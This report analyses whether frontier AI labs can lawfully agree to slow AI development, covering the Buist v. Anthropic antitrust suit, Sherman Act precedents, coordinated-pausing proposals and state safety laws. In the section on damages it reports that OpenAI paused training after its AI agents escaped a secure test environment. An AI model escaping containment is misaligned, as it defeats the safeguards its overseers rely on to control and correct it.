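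The number of labs also affects what a pause achieves. A lab with no competitors could pause without losing its lead. If nine others were close behind, one lab's pause would barely slow the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is strongest then, but all ten labs could make it. Amodei tried to escape this problem in September by calling for the labs to slow down together.

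## An agreement among labs to slow down, and the antitrust suit against it

Labs had publicly raised the idea of a joint slowdown months before Amodei's appeal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes an essay by the Anthropic Institute on AI systems that could design their own successors without human help. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including senior staff at several leading labs, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

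### Proposals from September to December

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He expected progress to "still seem fast". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to the industry standards body he had proposed in July.

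Amodei foresaw an antitrust problem. He wanted the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four subscribers sued.

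Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), dealt mainly with legislation. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab with a much stronger model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

On November 30 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they wanted to measure ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, then

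perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had picked at random from four words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and that labs could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push them toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

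OpenAI's proposal would be easier to verify than a general promise to slow down, because everyone could see whether a lab had passed the limit. But it would also set a numerical cap on the quality of competing products, which antitrust lawyers would immediately recognize as a restraint on competition.

### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. Their only claim is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and an order ending the agreement.

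The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of losing control of AI. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

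The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public, whereas plaintiffs in most conspiracy cases have to uncover a secret deal. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint, which cites only executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. But a company might also ask for a waiver simply because it wants to obey the law.

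The alleged harm is unusual too, because it is slower improvement rather than a higher subscription price. Levine (2026) explains this theory of a "quality-adjusted overcharge" in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. Subscribers pay for the best current models and for ongoing improvements, so if the companies agree to deliver those improvements more slowly, subscribers get less for the same price.

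Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month, and the slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, so the class loses $120 million a year, and triple damages come to $360 million. Under federal antitrust law, any one defendant can be liable for the whole sum. The total would grow quickly if the slowdown lasted, because the gap between the actual models and the ones competition would have produced would widen every month.

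### Weak points in the case

The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to plead facts that make an agreement plausible, not just allege that competitors behaved alike. "Dario is right" could be an opinion about an essay rather than an agreement, and none of the September replies set a speed limit, a starting date or a penalty.

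But an older case about films may help the plaintiffs. In 1934 the manager of a Texas theater chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and demanded that they make cheaper theaters raise their prices. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), although nobody had proved that the distributors talked to each other. The Court found it enough that each took part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". An essay addressed to the whole industry might be such an invitation. However, the distributors changed their contracts after the letters, while the plaintiffs cannot yet name a model that a lab delayed.

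The plaintiffs concede that the agreement had not yet affected customers when they sued, because developing a model takes months and they date the agreement to September. They argue that it had already changed what the companies had reason to invest in and release. That argument may support a court order against future harm better than damages for past harm.

The evidence also differs between defendants. OpenAI's policy chief described several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and executives of those companies had signed the July letter. The publicly reported case against SpaceXAI rests mostly on Musk's endorsement. The July letter is weak evidence of an illegal deal because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

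To prove damages, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how fast the models would have improved without an agreement. A lab may slow down for its own reasons. Fortune reported later in September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its AI agents had escaped a secure test environment. The plaintiffs would have to separate such pauses from any delay the labs had agreed on.

By early October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. According to Levine, OpenAI had until October 14 to respond and the other three had until October 15, and the first case conference was set for December 23. No court had certified the class or ruled on any of the allegations.

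### Slowing down as a limit on output

If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, the next issue is whether the court would condemn it per se. Felstead regards an agreement among competitors to limit output as the standard example of what antitrust law forbids. A joint pause would limit output because labs would agree to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

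The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason, not the per se rule, to limits on how many college football games could appear on television, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. It still found the limits illegal. AI labs would find it harder to qualify for the rule of reason, because each can build a model without any agreement with the others.

Antitrust enforcers have challenged agreements to slow innovation before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, even though they had the technology.

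In both car cases the agreement delayed a cleaner product, so protecting competition also protected public health. The labs would be delaying a product they consider dangerous. That difference matters morally, but to take it into account a judge would have to decide whether faster progress in AI is good for the public, and the Supreme Court has told judges not to decide such questions in antitrust cases.

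The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a decision later used to reject the broadcasters' defense of their Television Code. The Court called the engineers' safety argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

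Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an agreement among AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, and the Court knew this when it rejected the defense. The scale of the danger distinguishes the cases better, though few lab lawyers would want to rely on it in a trial that could end in triple damages.

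A lab could instead argue that a safety standard helps competition, an argument the Justice Department accepted in its 1994 letter on television violence. For example, a shared standard for testing AI models might make hospitals and banks more willing to buy them. This argument works poorly for a limit on capability, since most customers are paying for capability.

### When competitors punish rule-breakers themselves

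A slowdown would hold better if labs and their suppliers refused to deal with anyone who broke it. The Supreme Court considered that kind of private enforcement in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's members designed and made women's dresses. Other manufacturers copied the designs and sold the copies for less, which was generally legal because patents and copyright did not protect the designs.

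The Guild tried to stop the copying anyway. Members refused to sell to any store that stocked copies, and more than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran its own tribunals with a right of appeal, inspected members' books and fined members who sold to banned stores. Its members made more than 60 percent of the more expensive dresses, so most fashionable stores could not do without their products. In this report's terms, the Guild controlled a chokepoint and was likely to detect violations.

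The Court upheld an order to disband the scheme. It described the Guild as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own rules, courts and punishments, and held that the evils of copying could not justify the scheme. Even if copying had broken state law, the manufacturers had no right to combine to punish it. A private norm against developing more capable AI models would be even harder to defend, because developing them is lawful.

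Twenty years later the Court considered a norm meant to protect safety. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal to those it approved. A company called Radiant Burners alleged that the tests were not objective, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas to anyone using Radiant's heater, which the association had not approved. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Court ruled that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott. A household could not use the heater without gas, just as an independent producer's film could earn little without the studios' theaters.

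The Court later softened the rule for some joint refusals in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), holding that a buying cooperative does not automatically break the law by expelling a member. But it kept the harsher treatment for groups that have market power or control something competitors need. A court is more likely to allow a boycott by companies without that power, though such a boycott is also less likely to change anyone's behavior.

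### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. A lab whose model failed would pause work on it and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models. The labs would investigate the capability, add safeguards and resume when the models met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what would make a lab pause.

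In the first, each lab decides for itself under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this, because the labs have agreed to nothing. But this approach is unlikely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, called for all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow.

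The second version is a formal agreement to pause under defined conditions. It gives each lab some assurance that its rivals will pause too, but that assurance depends on the promises, inspections and penalties in the agreement. The less likely inspections are to catch a violation, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. Suppose a lab would gain $2 billion by secretly continuing to train during a six-month pause. If the others had a 10 percent chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion. With an 80 percent chance, a penalty of just over $2.5 billion would be enough.

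Felstead concludes that the features that would make a pause work are the same ones a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. A clear commitment states the terms of the agreement. A duty to notify other labs means that competitors learn that a product will be late. Inspection reports record that everyone kept to the limit, and a penalty clause shows that the limit was more than a shared opinion. A court might also refuse to enforce the penalty. The Hollywood studios' trade association never tried to collect its $25,000 fine, partly for this reason.

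In the third version, each lab would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, rather than with the other labs. The auditor would test all their models and order a pause when one failed. Felstead finds this easier to defend. The auditor could keep results confidential from competitors and justify each pause by a test result instead of a wish to slow the market. But one lab's failure would still stop another lab's work, and every lab would sign because it expected the others to sign. The distributors in *Interstate Circuit* also dealt separately with one company, and the Court found a single conspiracy.

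The fourth version is a law that requires labs to test their models and pause when they find dangerous capabilities. Labs wouldn't need to agree with each other to pause, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The pause would also no longer be a private norm.

Labs have strong reasons to want one of the binding versions. Felstead cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a lab that paused alone for six months would fall behind by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. It would have to trust its rivals a great deal to pause without a binding agreement.

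### Legal ways to cooperate

Much safety work does not limit what anyone may build, which makes it easier to protect from an antitrust suit than a coordinated pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, pooled computing power and shared technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, have an agreement to exchange safety information. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

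| Route | What it would offer | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | A published account of how federal enforcers judge safety cooperation | Customers and states can still sue |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intentions about one plan | Customers and states can still sue, and the department can change its mind |
| Joint research law of 1984 | The rule of reason, and no triple damages for ventures that notify the government | Excludes most restrictions on members' other research |
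| Defense Production Act | A defense to antitrust claims for approved voluntary agreements | The government must sponsor and supervise the agreement |
| New exemption | Protection for whatever conduct Congress names | Needs a majority in Congress |
| Legal duty to pause | No need for an agreement | Needs a majority in Congress |

Federal guidelines would be the easiest to issue. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into whether to write new ones. Several commenters asked for protection for joint safety work by AI labs. Felstead suggests using new guidelines to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. The agencies issued similar guidance in 2014, saying that companies could usually share information about cyber threats without breaking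 antitrust law.

A business review letter would give a more specific answer. The labs would describe their plan, and the Justice Department would say whether it currently intended to sue. The department's 1994 letter approved guidelines that nobody planned to enforce. A plan with inspections and penalties would be much harder to approve. Neither a letter nor guidelines would have stopped the subscribers in *Buist* from suing, because private plaintiffs do not need the department's permission.

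Existing statutes offer firmer protection for narrower conduct. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 could cover a joint laboratory for testing models, but it generally does not cover an agreement that restricts the members' other research, as a pause would. A 2015 law gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats, but expressly did not permit boycotts. Congress's 1990 exemption for television similarly let competitors talk but not exclude anyone.

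The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives the participants a defense to antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. A president who believed that AI endangered national security could use this power without waiting for Congress, but President Trump rejected the September proposals and called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy".

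The labs nonetheless asked for more protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In September, Amodei had described a considerably narrower waiver for conversations. That waiver would let labs compare risks and draft a plan, but they would need further protection to carry it out without antitrust risk.

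Felstead would prefer a statute that requires developers to stop when a model passes a defined capability threshold, though in June he saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon. The law would also have to specify who measures capability and who decides when work may resume. Labs would find these questions difficult to settle in a private agreement too, but a public body would have to justify its decisions, and courts could review them.

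### State laws that adopt the labs' own rules

Several states have turned parts of the labs' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

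Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Independent audits address the weakness King and Lenox found in the chemical industry's program, in which each company graded itself.

These laws avoid the antitrust problem because every lab has to comply individually. A lab that publishes its framework to obey California's law has not conspired with anyone. The laws also reduce the advantage of skipping a precaution, since competitors above the revenue threshold have the same duties.

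They still leave the labs considerable freedom. California's law does not set the capability level at which a lab must stop. A developer writes its own framework and can change it by publishing the new version and a justification. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause commitment under the law, as it did in February, though it would have had to explain why. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with revenue of more than $500 million, so publicity and lawsuits may matter more.

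A state could go further and let an industry board write and enforce safety rules, but it would have to actively supervise a board run by the industry to shield it from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board had ordered people without dental licenses to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board had no immunity from antitrust law, because practicing dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it. An AI safety board run by the labs would face the same objection, especially if it shut out a new competitor.

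### The case against trusting the labs with a slowdown

The critics include people who want more regulation and people who want less. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can create a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown, which could help the company keep its lead. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and reportedly planned to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

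Republicans in Washington made a similar point about power. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption that could let them collude and stifle competition. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the industry would shape regulation to serve itself. Large labs can afford expensive audits and evaluators more easily than new labs can, so this objection has some force against rules that require them, even if those rules also reduce danger.

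Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible if labs want a temporary agreement until a law takes effect. But an exemption could reduce the pressure for a law, since Congress might conclude that the industry was already handling the problem.

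The labs would gain financially from agreeing to slow down. Suppose four labs each spend $10 billion a year developing new models, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other three. If they agreed to develop at half the speed and this halved the cost, each would save $5 billion a year without falling behind the others. Television stations may have profited similarly from agreeing to limit advertising time. An outsider cannot tell from the agreement alone whether the labs wanted safety or profit, and they might well want both.

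The safety argument can still be right despite this criticism, since competition would do little to protect people who are not customers. But the criticism is a reason to prefer a narrow exemption to a broad one. Felstead favors cooperation on safety but opposes a general exemption for the labs and wants conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. Congress could, for example, require labs to publish their agreement, prove that a slowdown responds to a specific test result, and end the slowdown when an independent body finds that the danger has passed.

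### Labs outside the agreement

Even a lawful agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI would bind only those four. Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers could continue at full speed. Suppose an outsider starts L months behind, and the four labs slow to a fraction r of its speed. It draws level after

L / (1 − r) months

An outsider that starts six months behind catches up in six months if the four labs pause completely, in 12 months if they move at half its speed, and in 30 months if they move at 80 percent of its speed. A mild slowdown can therefore last much longer than a pause, but it gives safety researchers less extra time each month. The formula also assumes that the outsider's speed stays the same. A company that trains its models partly on the output of the leaders' models would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down, so it might take longer to catch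 up.

Anthropic wrote in its essay on self-improving AI that a useful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Including more labs in the agreement would reduce that danger but make the agreement harder to maintain.

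The four labs might try to impose their limit on outsiders through the chokepoints some of them control. Google, for instance, could stop renting computing power on its own to developers that refused to slow down. But if the four labs agreed not to deal with such developers, they would be doing what the dressmakers did in *Fashion Originators' Guild*. The refusal would also have the least effect on Chinese developers that run their models on Chinese clouds and chips.
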